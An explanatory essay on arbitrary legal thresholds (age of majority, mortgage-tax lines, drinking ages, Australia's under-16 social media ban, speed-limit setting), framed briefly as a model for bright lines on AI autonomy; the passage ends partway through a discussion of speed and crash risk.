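# Arbitrary legal thresholds as models for bright lines on AI autonomy

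## Rules, standards and lines drawn at arbitrary points

A legal threshold, or bright line, is an exact point on a scale at which legal treatment changes. Most countries set one at age 18, when people gain the right to vote and make binding contracts. Others apply to drivers' speed and blood alcohol, cash deposits at banks and, in recent laws, the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Proposals for AI would add thresholds for how much a system may decide without a person's approval.

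Legal thresholds such as the age of majority divide a continuous scale at a single point. A person aged 17 years and 364 days hardly differs from one aged 18, and no teacher or doctor could tell them apart by their conduct. Yet the law holds the 18-year-old to a signed lease and generally lets the younger person cancel one. One day seems far too little to justify that difference, and the same objection applies to any other birthday a legislature might have picked. Such a threshold is arbitrary in the narrow sense that there are reasons to place it within a certain range but none to place it at its exact point.

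### The sorites argument

Philosophers know the complaint in a much older form, the sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, so by taking grains one at a time a patient person arrives at a single grain that still counts as a heap. Turned against the age of majority, the argument runs like this:

1. The law may treat two people differently only if a relevant difference separates them.
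2. One day of age makes no relevant difference to anyone's maturity.
3. So the law may not treat anyone differently from a person one day older.
4. A chain of roughly 6,600 such pairs links a newborn child to an adult of 18.
5. So the law must treat the newborn child and the adult alike.

Step 5 is absurd, so an earlier step is false. Some philosophers think that one particular grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, but that nobody can know which. Others think that "heap" has borderline cases, where it is neither true nor false that the sand is a heap. A legislature can set an age threshold without resolving this dispute. Maturity develops gradually, and the threshold settles how officials, shopkeepers and landlords are to act without identifying the day on which maturity begins.

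When applied to law, the argument is weakest at its first step, which is that every difference in treatment must rest on a difference between the two people on either side of the line. A legislature can also draw a line because everyone needs some known point, and that reason concerns the whole population rather than the pair at the boundary. Similarly, a court that must hear a case in June has good reason to fix a date but no reason to prefer the 11th to the 12th. Choosing the 11th is not irrational on that account, though choosing a day when the court is closed would be.

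### Holmes's answer

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave this answer in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100 of debt but exempted debts that matured within five years. Lenders had little choice but to record, because an unrecorded mortgage was not valid against later buyers and creditors. Louisville Gas & Electric recorded a deed securing $18,805,000 of thirty-year bonds, paid the $37,610 tax under protest, and sued.

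Five justices held that the tax denied the company equal protection of the laws. Justice George Sutherland wrote for them that two loans might be identical except that one ran for 60 months and the other for 59. He accepted that Kentucky could charge more for a longer loan, but he objected to a scheme in which one borrower paid the full tax and the next paid nothing.

Holmes replied that once the law distinguishes night from day, or childhood from maturity, somebody has to fix the point of change. He conceded that the point, taken by itself, "might as well or nearly as well be a little more to one side". But nobody can find a better one by mathematics or logic, so judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

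In a second dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis described how Kentucky had arrived at five years. The state's tax commission proposed to exempt loans of under three years and tax the rest at 25 cents. The House changed three years to five, the Senate changed it back, the House refused, and the Senate gave way. The bill passed with five years and a rate of 20 cents. No calculation produced the five-year figure, but the legislators did have reasons for separating short loans from long ones. Most short loans were small personal notes, many under $300, or mortgages on the borrower's own home. The public register named the lender, who then usually paid the annual property tax. Long loans were mostly large bond issues whose holders the assessors could not trace. These facts justify a line somewhere among the middle years, but they don't show whether three or five is the better number.

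Brandeis also listed equally fine lines that the Court had already upheld: a mine inspection law that applied to mines with six employees but not five, a fire inspection law for hotels with fifty or more rooms, and a ban on herding sheep within two miles of a house. The dissenters lost by one vote, but their view of line-drawing later prevailed. In *U.S. Railroad Retirement Board v. Fritz* (1980), the Court treated exactly where to draw such a line as a matter for legislatures.

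Near the best point for a threshold, evidence gives little reason to prefer one value over another. Suppose that an age threshold of x years causes harm both by barring mature people and by admitting immature people, and that the total harm, in arbitrary units, is C(x) = 100 + 2(x − 18.3)². The figures are invented, but any smooth curve with a lowest point is similarly flat close to it. The best age is 18.3. A threshold of 18 gives a total of 100.18 and a threshold of 19 gives 100.98, a difference far smaller than the error in any real estimate of the curve. A threshold of 12 gives 179.38. Evidence can therefore rule out 12 with confidence but can barely distinguish 18 from 19, so the choice between those two is settled by a round number, custom or a bargain between two legislative chambers.

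### Rules and standards

Nothing so far shows that the law needs a number. Lawyers distinguish a rule, whose content is fixed before anyone acts ("no more than 65 miles an hour"), from a standard, whose content a judge or official settles afterwards by looking at the case ("drive at a reasonable speed"). *Rules and Standards in International Law* (Bodansky, 2003) gives the usual American illustration, a pair of cases about drivers at railway crossings. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes held that a driver must stop and look, and must get out of the vehicle if there is no other way to be sure the track is clear. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Cardozo replaced this rule with a standard of reasonable caution. A driver who got out to check could be killed by a train that arrived while he was walking back and starting the engine.

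*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), the usual reference on the choice between the two, treats it as a question of when to work out what the law requires. A legislature that writes a rule does this work at the start, through the study and argument needed to settle the rule's content. A standard takes less work to write, but afterwards each person who wants to comply has to work out what it requires, often with a lawyer's help, and each court has to do so again for the case before it.

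In an invented example, a rule costs $1,000,000 to make and $10 per use, while a standard costs $100,000 to make and $100 per use.

| Number of applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,010,000 | $200,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $11,000,000 | $100,100,000 |

The rule and the standard cost the same at 10,000 applications. Below that the standard is cheaper, and above it the rule's advantage grows with every case, so a rule suits frequent conduct such as driving. The rule's advantage also depends on the cases being similar. If the conduct falls into forty kinds and each needs its own million-dollar study, the rule costs $40,000,000 to make and the break-even point rises to about 443,000 applications. In a field that changes quickly, the legislature must also pay the cost of making the rule again whenever the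 old one becomes outdated.

People are also more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so Kaplow expects them to follow a rule more closely than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. He treats when the law's content is decided as a separate question from how detailed it is, as does his later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule can run to hundreds of clauses, and a judge can apply a standard crudely, so some objections to rules apply only to simple ones.

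### Errors on both sides of the line

A simple rule can cover cases it shouldn't and miss cases it should cover. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), gives the example of a restaurant owner who puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign to keep out animals that annoy the customers. The sign is over-inclusive because it excludes a quiet, well-trained dog that would annoy nobody. It is also under-inclusive because it admits other creatures, and some people, who are far more annoying than most dogs. "Dog" is a proxy, the thing a rule measures in place of what its author cares about. Age is a proxy for maturity, and the term of a loan was Kentucky's proxy for the kind of lending that escaped property tax.

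An official who looked past the proxy in every case, admitting the good dog and ejecting the bad customer, would turn the rule back into a standard. For Schauer, a rule must have some force even where its purpose would favor a different result. A legislature that chooses a rule therefore accepts its errors in exchange for the low cost and predictability that Kaplow describes. Moving the line does not remove these errors. A higher age of majority admits fewer immature people but bars a larger number of mature ones.

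Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, uses contract law to examine how rules and standards affect private conduct, and connects the dispute between them to a deeper one between individualism and altruism. He argues that a rule gives everyone the same exact information, including people who wish others harm. Such a person can deliberately do as much damage as the rule permits, confident that no court will intervene. A standard such as "good faith" leaves the same person unsure what a court will allow, which deters some of the harm. But that uncertainty also deters honest people who would have done nothing wrong.

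The gain from staying just below a threshold depends on what happens at the threshold. Brandeis gave the example of an Illinois inheritance tax that the Court had upheld. An heir who received $10,000 paid 3 per cent and kept $9,700. An heir who received $10,001 paid 4 per cent on the whole sum and kept $9,600.96, so the extra dollar left the heir $99.04 worse off. This is a notch, a sudden jump in cost or duty at a threshold that makes it worth staying just below. Every legacy from $10,001 up to about $10,104 left the heir with less than a legacy of $10,000, so a competent lawyer would have made sure that few clients received a legacy in that range.

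When many people respond to a notch, they cluster on its favourable side. Economists call this bunching and measure it by comparing the number of cases just below the threshold with the number expected under a smooth distribution. Bunching is evidence that people know where the line is and can control the quantity it applies to. Bunching alone does not show harm, since a driver who slows from 70 to 64 because the limit is 65 is doing what the legislature wanted.

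Legislatures often back up a rule with a standard, so that people who stay just within the rule can still be punished for harmful conduct. A driver who obeys the posted limit in thick fog, for example, can still be guilty of careless driving. Because prosecutors need the standard only for unusual cases, it takes less work to administer than one that has to govern everyone. Montana for a time had no numerical speed limit for daytime driving and relied on the standard alone. A backstop standard does bring back some of the uncertainty that the rule was meant to remove, and if a court used it freely, the numerical limit would have little effect.

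### Should the consequences be graded instead?

Adam Kolber has made the most systematic objection to arbitrary legal thresholds. In "Smooth and Bumpy Laws" (2014), he calls a legal relationship smooth if a small change in the input, such as the harm a person did, produces a small change in the output, such as the sentence. It is bumpy if a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, or if a large change in the input can produce no change at all. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he argues that the leading theories of punishment are smooth because harm and blame come in degrees, so a person who deserves slightly more blame deserves slightly more punishment. Criminal codes, however, sort killings into a few categories, and a jury that finds a defendant slightly more culpable could convict for murder instead of manslaughter, which can add decades to the sentence.

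Bumps also magnify mistakes. If punishment rose gradually with blame, a jury that slightly misjudged the blame would get the sentence slightly wrong. At a bump, the same error can change the sentence drastically. Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that people often argue over where a line belongs without saying what follows from falling on one side of it, so they cannot tell a real disagreement from a verbal one. He recommends smoothing the law where possible, and thinking about it in smoother terms where that isn't possible.

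He objects to bumpy laws, whether they are rules or standards. A fine of $10 for each mile an hour over the limit is a smooth rule, and full liability for anyone found careless, with none for anyone found careful, is a bumpy standard. The mortgage taxes that Brandeis collected show how far a legislature can smooth a rule. Oklahoma charged 2 cents per $100 on loans of under two years and added 2 cents at two, three, four and five years, up to a top rate of 10 cents. On a debt the size of the Louisville company's, crossing the five-year line would have cost an extra $3,761 in Oklahoma, against $37,610 in Kentucky. The line would have been just as arbitrary, but the penalty for crossing it and the reward for avoiding it would have been a tenth as large. On this reading, Sutherland's majority was wrong to ask for a reason that separates 59 months from 60, but right that the size of the jump needs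 its own defence.

Thresholds are defended partly because they take less work to apply. A graded scheme requires an official to find out where on the scale each case lies, whereas a threshold requires the official to find out only which side of the line it falls on. Finding the exact position is easy for a loan, whose term is written in the deed, but it would be a large task for blame or maturity, and the parties could dispute every point on the scale rather than just one.

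A second reply is that a sharp threshold gives people clear notice of the rule. A shopkeeper who deals with young strangers needs to know at the counter whether a contract will bind them, and can remember "eighteen" but could not use a schedule that bound a customer of sixteen to 60 per cent of the price and a customer of seventeen to 80 per cent. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, names fairness, proportionality and predictability as values the law combines. The first two favour gradual rules, while predictability often favours sharp thresholds, at least for people without lawyers.

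A finely graded scale also gives officials more discretion. Unless the input is something as plain as months or miles an hour, somebody has to judge the degree, and that judgment affects every case instead of only those near a boundary. Two judges who agree that a defendant is guilty may differ widely on whether his blame is six-tenths or eight-tenths, and an appeal court would struggle to say which was mistaken. Kolber can answer that bumpy laws just move discretion to the prosecutor who picks the charge, where fewer people can see it.

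Neither sharp thresholds nor smoothed ones are better in every case. Smoothing works best when officials can easily measure the input and the legal consequence can vary in amount, as taxes and fines do. It helps little when the outcome is a yes or a no. A person either has a driving licence or does not. A legislature can attach conditions to the licence, but each condition needs its own threshold.

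### How one step makes the next likelier

People who doubt a threshold often worry more about where it will be in ten years than about where it is now. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, describes how such shifts could happen. A slippery-slope argument opposes a step A, acceptable or even good in itself, because A will make a worse step B more likely. The argument is about what voters, legislators and judges will do, and Volokh calls it psychological rather than logical in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*. The sorites argument, by contrast, is about logical implication. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, claim only that the later step becomes more likely, not that it becomes likely or inevitable.

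Volokh's running example is the fear that gun registration might lead to gun confiscation. The simplest way this could happen is that registration lowers the cost of confiscation. Suppose confiscation would cost 10 units without a registry but only 2 once the police have a list of owners and addresses. A voter who thinks confiscation is worth 5 units would oppose it before registration and support it afterwards, without having changed her mind about guns.

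Other mechanisms depend on dissatisfaction with the halfway position. Some voters would accept either no restriction or an effective one, but dislike a restriction that everybody flouts. If A is widely ignored, they move on to B. An intermediate position can also be too hard to administer. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh recalls that the Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech protection, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to apply.

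A may also change attitudes. People tend to infer from a law's existence that the reasons behind it are sound, as Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, and then to accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Judges do something similar when they defer to the policy judgements in earlier decisions that do not strictly bind them. Small steps also escape resistance because each looks too minor to fight over. A may also change who holds power. A law that gives the vote to a new group alters the electorate that will decide on B, and a visible victory for one side can persuade wavering politicians that it is winning.

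An exact numerical threshold is easy to administer, so it seldom has the trouble that nearly ended the obscenity test. But there is no reason to choose that exact point over one close to it, so nobody can give a principled objection to moving it slightly, or to moving it slightly again. One protection is to make the line hard to change. Volokh discusses constitutions as a way to do this, because voters who trust a firm barrier against policy B can accept a useful policy A without fearing that it will lead to B.

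His article catalogues ways in which slippage could happen, with examples, and leaves measuring how often each occurs to future econometric, historical and psychological research. Enoch's *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* gives another reason for caution. It argues that slippery-slope arguments rely on people being bad at making distinctions, and that such people will also be bad at telling sound slippery-slope arguments from unsound ones. By the same reasoning, they should not start using them. A prediction that a particular line will slip therefore needs a named mechanism and some sign that it is operating.

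### Four ways a line can fail

Slippage is only one way for a threshold to stop doing its work, and it helps to separate the ways by who is acting.

People covered by a rule avoid it by arranging, splitting or relabelling their conduct so that it falls on the favourable side of the threshold. A Kentucky lender could have written a loan for 59 months with an understanding that both parties would renew it. The state had reason to expect this, since its tax commission complained in 1916 of the "numerous ingenious and decidedly reprehensible methods" by which owners of mortgages escaped tax. Avoidance differs from simple compliance because it changes the measured quantity but leaves the harm the same. A lender who really does lend for shorter periods is complying with the rule.

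Proxy drift occurs when the world changes around a fixed number and weakens its link to the risk, even if nobody tries to get around the rule. Several of the laws Brandeis listed used a threshold of $500, including an inheritance tax exemption and a tax on telephone companies. If those figures had stayed in force while prices rose, the exemption would eventually have sheltered almost nobody and the tax would have applied to almost every company, although no legislator had voted for either result.

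Officials create a tolerance band when they decline to enforce a rule just beyond its written limit. If police on a road posted at 65 stop nobody driving below 72, drivers learn to treat 72 as the limit. A narrow band is defensible because instruments err and courts dislike trivial cases. A wide band is in effect a second threshold that no legislature chose, and officials can still enforce the written limit against any driver they dislike.

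Relocation is a change in the line's position by those entitled to make it. Minnesota taxed mortgages of more than five years at a higher rate, and in 1921 it moved the boundary to five years and sixty days, presumably so that an ordinary five-year loan with some slack in its dates would still be taxed at the lower rate. Such a move can repair a line that avoidance or drift has damaged, but it can also be the first of Volokh's steps. An observer cannot tell which from the new number alone. Better evidence is the reason given by the people who moved the line, and whether that reason would equally justify moving it again.

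## The age of majority

In England the age of majority was 21 for most of the last eight centuries, and it has been 18 since 1970. Neither number came from a study of when people grow up. Early Germanic peoples let boys come of age much sooner, at 12 among the Salian Franks and 15 among the Ripuarians, according to *The Squire Was Usually Dubbed a Knight at Twenty-One* (2020). T. E. James, in "The Age of Majority" (1960), attributes the rise to 21 to changes in warfare. Armour became heavier and fighting on horseback took longer to learn, so a boy who inherited land held in return for military service needed more years before he could serve. A late majority also benefited his lord, who kept the profits of the land until the heir came of age.

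At first, the age of 21 applied only to this class. *Glanvill*, a treatise on English law from the late 1180s, gives 21 for the heir of a knight and 15 for the heir of a free tenant who owed no military service. A townsman's son came of age when he could count money, measure cloth and manage his father's business, which is a standard rather than a rule. The knights' age gradually spread to everyone else. Parliament removed the original reason for 21 when it abolished military tenures in 1660, but the age of majority stayed at 21 for three more centuries.

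### From 21 to 18

In 1965 the British government appointed a committee under a judge, John Latey, to consider whether 21 was still the right age of majority. Its methods were unusual for a legal inquiry and included opinion polls and college workshops, according to UK Parliament's *Report of the Committee on the Age of Majority*. The committee concluded in 1967 that the history behind 21 was irrelevant to modern life, that young people were maturing earlier, and that by 18 most were ready for adult rights and duties. These are reasons to lower the age from 21, but they don't favour 18 over 17 or 19. According to a government statement in Hansard (1968), all eleven members wanted to remove most of the limits on people between 18 and 21, but only nine wanted to remove them all.

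Parliament adopted 18 in the *Family Law Reform Act 1969*. It also had to settle exactly when a person reaches an age. The common law put that moment at the start of the day before the birthday, and the Act moved it to the start of the birthday itself. Other jurisdictions then drew on the British work. In Australia, the NSW Law Reform Commission agreed with Latey's main recommendations and used his report to shorten its own.

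In the United States, the change began when Congress lowered the draft age to 18 in 1942. For the next three decades, campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Congress lowered the voting age to 18 by statute in 1970, but that December the Supreme Court held in *Oregon v. Mitchell* that Congress could do this only for federal elections, not state ones. States that kept 21 now faced the expense of running separate electoral rolls for federal and state elections. The states ratified the 26th Amendment, which set the age at 18 for both, on 1 July 1971, about a hundred days after Congress proposed it. The expense of administering the halfway position had made the next step easier to accept, which is one of the mechanisms Volokh describes.

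The amendment covers only voting, but most states went on to lower their general age of majority to 18, and about thirty lowered their drinking age. Researchers linked the lower drinking age to road deaths among young people, and in 1984 Congress voted to withhold part of a state's highway money if it let people under 21 buy alcohol. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21. No state had to raise its voting age to do this, because the two thresholds were separate by then.

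Most legal systems now have many such lines. In England prosecutors can charge a child of 10, a 16-year-old can consent to surgery, a 17-year-old can drive a car, and nobody under 21 can adopt a child. The US Constitution requires members of the House to be at least 25, senators 30 and the president 35. Separate lines make the law harder to remember, but they let a legislature move one when the evidence about that activity changes.

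### *Roper* and the evidence on maturity

In 1993 Christopher Simmons, aged 17, broke into a woman's house in Missouri with a younger friend, tied her up and threw her from a bridge. He told his friends beforehand that they could "get away with it" because they were minors. He reasoned like the calculating wrongdoer in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, but he had the rule wrong. Missouri tried 17-year-olds as adults, and a jury sentenced him to death.

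In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that no state may execute a person for a crime committed before the age of 18. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that adolescents are generally more reckless than adults, give way more easily to their peers, and have characters that are still forming. He admitted that these differences do not disappear at 18, and that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be. But he wrote that "a line must be drawn", and he put it at 18 because society already used that age for many purposes.

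The Court could instead have let each jury weigh the defendant's youth, as Justice Sandra Day O'Connor preferred in her dissent. She accepted that 17-year-olds are less mature on average but thought juries could identify the exceptions. Kennedy doubted this, because the brutality of a murder might overwhelm any argument based on youth. At Simmons's trial, the prosecutor had even told the jury that Simmons's age made him more frightening. Kennedy also noted that psychiatrists' diagnostic rules did not allow them to diagnose antisocial personality disorder in anyone under 18. If experts would not make that judgement about a 17-year-old, he saw little reason to ask jurors to make a similar one with a life at stake. He therefore favoured a rule because case-by-case judgement is unreliable, which is a separate argument from Kaplow's about cost.

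Justice Antonin Scalia, also dissenting, accused the American Psychological Association of changing its position. It had told the Court in a 1990 abortion case that adolescents could make such a decision about as competently as adults, but in *Roper* it argued that people under 18 were too immature to face execution.

Steinberg and colleagues answered him in "Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?" (2009). They tested 935 people aged 10 to 30 on basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and verbal fluency, and on what they called psychosocial maturity, which covered impulsiveness, sensation-seeking, the perception of risk, resistance to peer pressure, and attention to the future. Cognitive scores rose until about 16 and then levelled off. Psychosocial scores hardly differed between the ages of 10 and 17 and improved afterwards. People aged 16 and 17 scored lower than those aged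 22 and over, and people aged 18 to 21 scored lower than those aged 26 and over. On this evidence, both of the Association's positions could be right. A patient deciding about an abortion usually has time to think and adults to consult, while many crimes happen quickly and in the company of friends.

A single cutoff at 18 comes about two years after reasoning levels off and several years before self-control does. The finding supports a lower age for considered decisions and a higher one for decisions made in haste, but it does not give an exact age for either. The study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen replied in the same journal that a young person's competence varies so much with the task and the support available that a few laboratory measures are a poor basis for legal ages.

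### Moving one line to 21

Massachusetts barred life sentences without parole for people under 18 in 2013. In *Commonwealth v. Mattis* (2024), its highest court extended the ban, by four votes to three, to people who were 18, 19 or 20 at the time of the crime. Sheldon Mattis was 18 when he gave a gun to Nyasani Watt, 17, who shot and killed a 16-year-old boy. Because of their ages, Watt could seek parole but Mattis could not. The majority relied on a trial judge's findings that people aged 18 to 20 resemble younger adolescents in their impulsiveness, their response to peers and their capacity to change. The dissenters thought the legislature should decide when adulthood begins for sentencing.

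The decision changed one penalty and left 18 in place for voting, contracts and trial in adult court. There is some doubt about whether 21 will hold, because the science behind the change extends past that age. Steinberg and colleagues had found differences between people aged 18 to 21 and people aged 26 and over, and a lawyer for a 22-year-old can cite that finding. But the evidence before the court concerned only people aged 18 to 20, and 21, unlike 23 or 24, was already an established threshold in Massachusetts, as the minimum age for buying alcohol and tobacco and for entering casinos.

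### A standard below the age limit

A legislature or court can also keep an age limit and soften its effect. In England the Family Law Reform Act lets anyone aged 16 or 17 consent to medical treatment as an adult can, but it did not settle whether a younger child could ever consent. In 1980 the health department told doctors that in exceptional cases they could give contraceptive advice and treatment to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under that age, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful.

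Victoria Gillick lost *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985) in the House of Lords by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. He warned against imposing "fixed limits where nature knows only a continuous process". The result combines a rule with a standard, since a doctor may rely on a 16-year-old's age but has to assess a 15-year-old's understanding.

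This removes some of the rule's errors, since a mature 15-year-old no longer needs a parent's permission, but it brings in the usual difficulties of a standard. In 2020 the High Court said that a child aged 13 or under was highly unlikely to be able to consent to puberty-blocking drugs. The Court of Appeal set that guidance aside the next year because the assessment belonged to doctors. The arrangement works better in medicine than in a bar, because a doctor already has to talk to the patient and can learn a good deal about her understanding that way, while a bartender serving a queue of strangers can only check ID.

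### What happens on the birthday

The sorites argument in the previous section relied on the premise that one day of age makes no relevant difference to anyone's maturity. Economists use the same premise to estimate the effects of age limits. If people just below a limit are otherwise like people just above it, any sudden change in behaviour at the limit probably comes from the law. Studies that make this comparison use a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the people below the limit and another to those above it, then measures the gap between the two trends at the limit.

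Carpenter and Dobkin used the design in "The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality" (2009), combining health surveys with US death records. At 21, the number of days on which people drank rose by 21 per cent. The death rate rose by 9 per cent, or roughly eight extra deaths a year per 100,000 people, mainly from road accidents, suicide and alcohol itself. They accounted separately for the birthday and the day after it, so birthday celebrations alone do not explain the increase. The limit had a large effect even though many Americans under 21 drink illegally.

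Lee and McCrary looked for a similar jump at 18, when offenders in Florida leave the juvenile system and face much harsher sentences. In "The Deterrence Effect of Prison" (2009) they tracked individual offenders' felony arrests over time. The odds of offending fell by only about 2 per cent at 18, and the margin of error ruled out a fall of 11 per cent or more. From this they calculated that lengthening sentences by 10 per cent would reduce offending by young people by 1.3 per cent at most. They also found little sign of crimes bunching in the week before offenders turned 18, as would be expected if offenders timed their crimes to avoid the harsher sentences.

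The two results differ partly because of who applies the threshold, and when. A shop checks a customer's age before selling the beer, whereas a court imposes the longer sentence months after the offence, and only if the police catch the offender. Steinberg and colleagues found that teenagers scored low on attention to the future, which fits this explanation, though neither of the two studies tests it. The two studies also do not identify the best age, since a drinking age of 20 or 22 might produce a similar jump in deaths at that birthday.

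### Why birth dates resist avoidance, and Australia's test

A birth date is unusually hard to manipulate. A parent and an official record it years before anybody gains from changing it, and the person cannot split, postpone or relabel it. The reliable record matters as much as the date. A feudal ward had to prove that he was 21 before he could claim his inheritance, and Hurstfield describes the procedure for proving age as thoroughly unreliable. Birth dates are also easier to manipulate when the reward is immediate. In May 2004 the Australian government announced a payment of A$3,000 for each child born from 1 July onwards. "Born on the First of July" (Gans and Leigh, 2009) estimates that parents and doctors moved more than 1,000 births to qualify.

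Australia has since tested an age limit in a setting where proof of age is not routinely checked. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The age limit is exact, but deciding whether a platform has met its duty requires judgment. The law does not punish children or their parents.

The results so far are poor. eSafety, the online safety regulator, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share using these platforms fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). Part of the gap arises because the law restricts accounts as a proxy for exposure, and a child can watch many YouTube videos without logging in.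 A tenth of the whole sample had lost their accounts but still used the platforms.

Children kept their accounts mainly because platforms enforced the age limit weakly, and less often because they evaded it. When eSafety asked these children why they still had an account, allowing several answers, 50.2 per cent said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1 per cent said their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2 per cent said they had passed an age check that got their age wrong. Only 12 per cent had used tricks such as make-up or somebody else's identity card, and 7.4 per cent had used software that hides a user's location.

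*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) independently reports similar findings. The study recruited 436 adolescents and questioned 408 of them again after three months. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, and between 15 and 19 per cent, depending on age group, had used a fake account. The study also tested for a jump in daily use at 16, using Carpenter and Dobkin's design, but that comparison included only 87 people. The estimated gap was about 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the result is compatible with almost any effect, including a useful one.

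Many platforms that check age estimate it from a photograph of the user's face. Mint's *Social-media curbs for kids are not working in Asia* notes that the software is poor at telling 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) records that some platforms made matters worse by letting children repeat a check until it put them at 16 or over. If a check wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt were independent, a child who tried five times would have a 67 per cent chance of getting through (1 − 0.8⁵). Attempts with the same face are not really independent, but a child can make them less alike by changing the lighting.

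Ministers have compared Australia's social media ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is partly justified, since Carpenter and Dobkin found that an age limit can change behaviour a good deal even when many people break it. But American shops and bars had decades of practice checking identity cards, whereas half of the Australian children with accounts had not yet faced any age check.

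eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the regulator must prove a platform failed to take reasonable steps, not just that children still have accounts. That evidence takes time to gather. The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government* reports that by early November 2026 the government was still preparing its first enforcement lawsuit, and the High Court had heard but not decided Reddit's challenge to the law. The government has also sought to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and to let the regulator demand platforms' internal data. This fits Volokh's prediction that lawmakers who see people flouting a restriction will respond with a stricter one.

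Later that month Parliament added a broader standard, a "digital duty of care" that requires internet companies to act against harmful content and features. The duty takes effect in a year and carries fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue, according to *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). Because it concerns what platforms show people, it could protect 15-year-olds who get past the age check as well as 16-year-olds, who are old enough to use the platforms. The industry objects that companies cannot tell in advance what the duty requires, which is a common objection to standards.

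## Speed limits

A speed limit is harder to enforce than an age limit because drivers can change their speed within seconds, while nobody can change their age. Police also have to measure speed as it happens, since no certificate records it. Another difficulty is that American engineers have often based the limit on the speeds of the drivers it is supposed to restrain.

### How engineers choose the number

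In the United States, legislatures set a default limit for each class of road, such as 25 miles an hour (mph) in business districts. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a road authority can replace this default on a particular stretch after an engineering study. In these studies, engineers have traditionally relied on the 85th-percentile speed, which 85 per cent of vehicles stay at or below when traffic flows freely. For example, according to Streetsblog's *Engineering Group Helps Battle High Speed Limits* (2019), if 85 per cent of drivers stay below 40 mph, the limit becomes 40, even if that is a bit too fast for the road.

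Choosing the 85th percentile is arbitrary in the same sense as choosing 18 as the age of adulthood. If speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 mph, the 80th and 90th percentiles are less than 3 mph apart, and US signs can show only multiples of 5 mph.

The practical argument for the method is that people tend to obey a limit that matches how they already drive. The main objection is that it is circular, because it bases the rule on the behaviour the rule is meant to govern. Drivers also have a reason to choose speeds that are too high, since they gain from a faster trip while other people bear some of the harm from crashes and pollution (van Benthem 2015). A speed that suits 85 per cent of drivers may therefore be too fast once everyone else's interests count.

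Drivers' response to the posted limit determines whether limits set this way keep rising. Suppose that on some road the 85th-percentile speed is 42 + 0.4L mph, where L is the posted limit (the figures are invented). With a limit of 55, the 85th-percentile speed is 64, so engineers post 65. The 85th-percentile speed then rises to 68, so they post 70. At that limit the 85th-percentile speed is also 70, so the increases stop. But if drivers always went 9 mph over the posted limit, every new study would justify another increase.

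The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has reduced the role of the 85th percentile speed in its national manual on signs and signals. It explained in the Federal Register (2023) that it had moved drivers' speeds from the binding text on engineering studies to a list of six recommended factors, which also includes the road's surroundings, physical features and crash record. The agency added that neither the old text nor the new one required a limit at the 85th percentile, although many commenters believed otherwise.

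The current manual, FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), still advises a limit within 5 mph of the 85th-percentile speed on freeways, expressways and rural highways, unless another factor points to a different figure. On main roads through towns and suburbs, it says engineers should not use that speed without considering the other factors. Engineers should consider redesigning the road or increasing enforcement if drivers go well over the limit and the surroundings do not justify a higher one, or if past studies show speeds creeping upwards. The second condition addresses the circularity of basing limits on how fast people already drive. According to the Federal Register (2026), a revision that took effect in March 2026 made only minor technical and editorial corrections.

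Practice still varies between states. In Texas, TxDOT's *Regulatory Speed Signs (R2 Series)* bases posted limits on the 85th-percentile speed, though TxDOT's *Variation from 85th Percentile* lets engineers set them as much as 12 mph lower for reasons such as narrow pavement, curves or past crashes.

### How risk changes with speed

The usual description of how speed affects safety is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed. Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Management Tool* summarises it in a rule of thumb: when average speed rises by 1 per cent, crashes that cause injury rise by about 2 per cent and fatal crashes by about 4 per cent. For fatal crashes, the formula is:

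new number = old number × (new average speed ÷ old average speed)⁴

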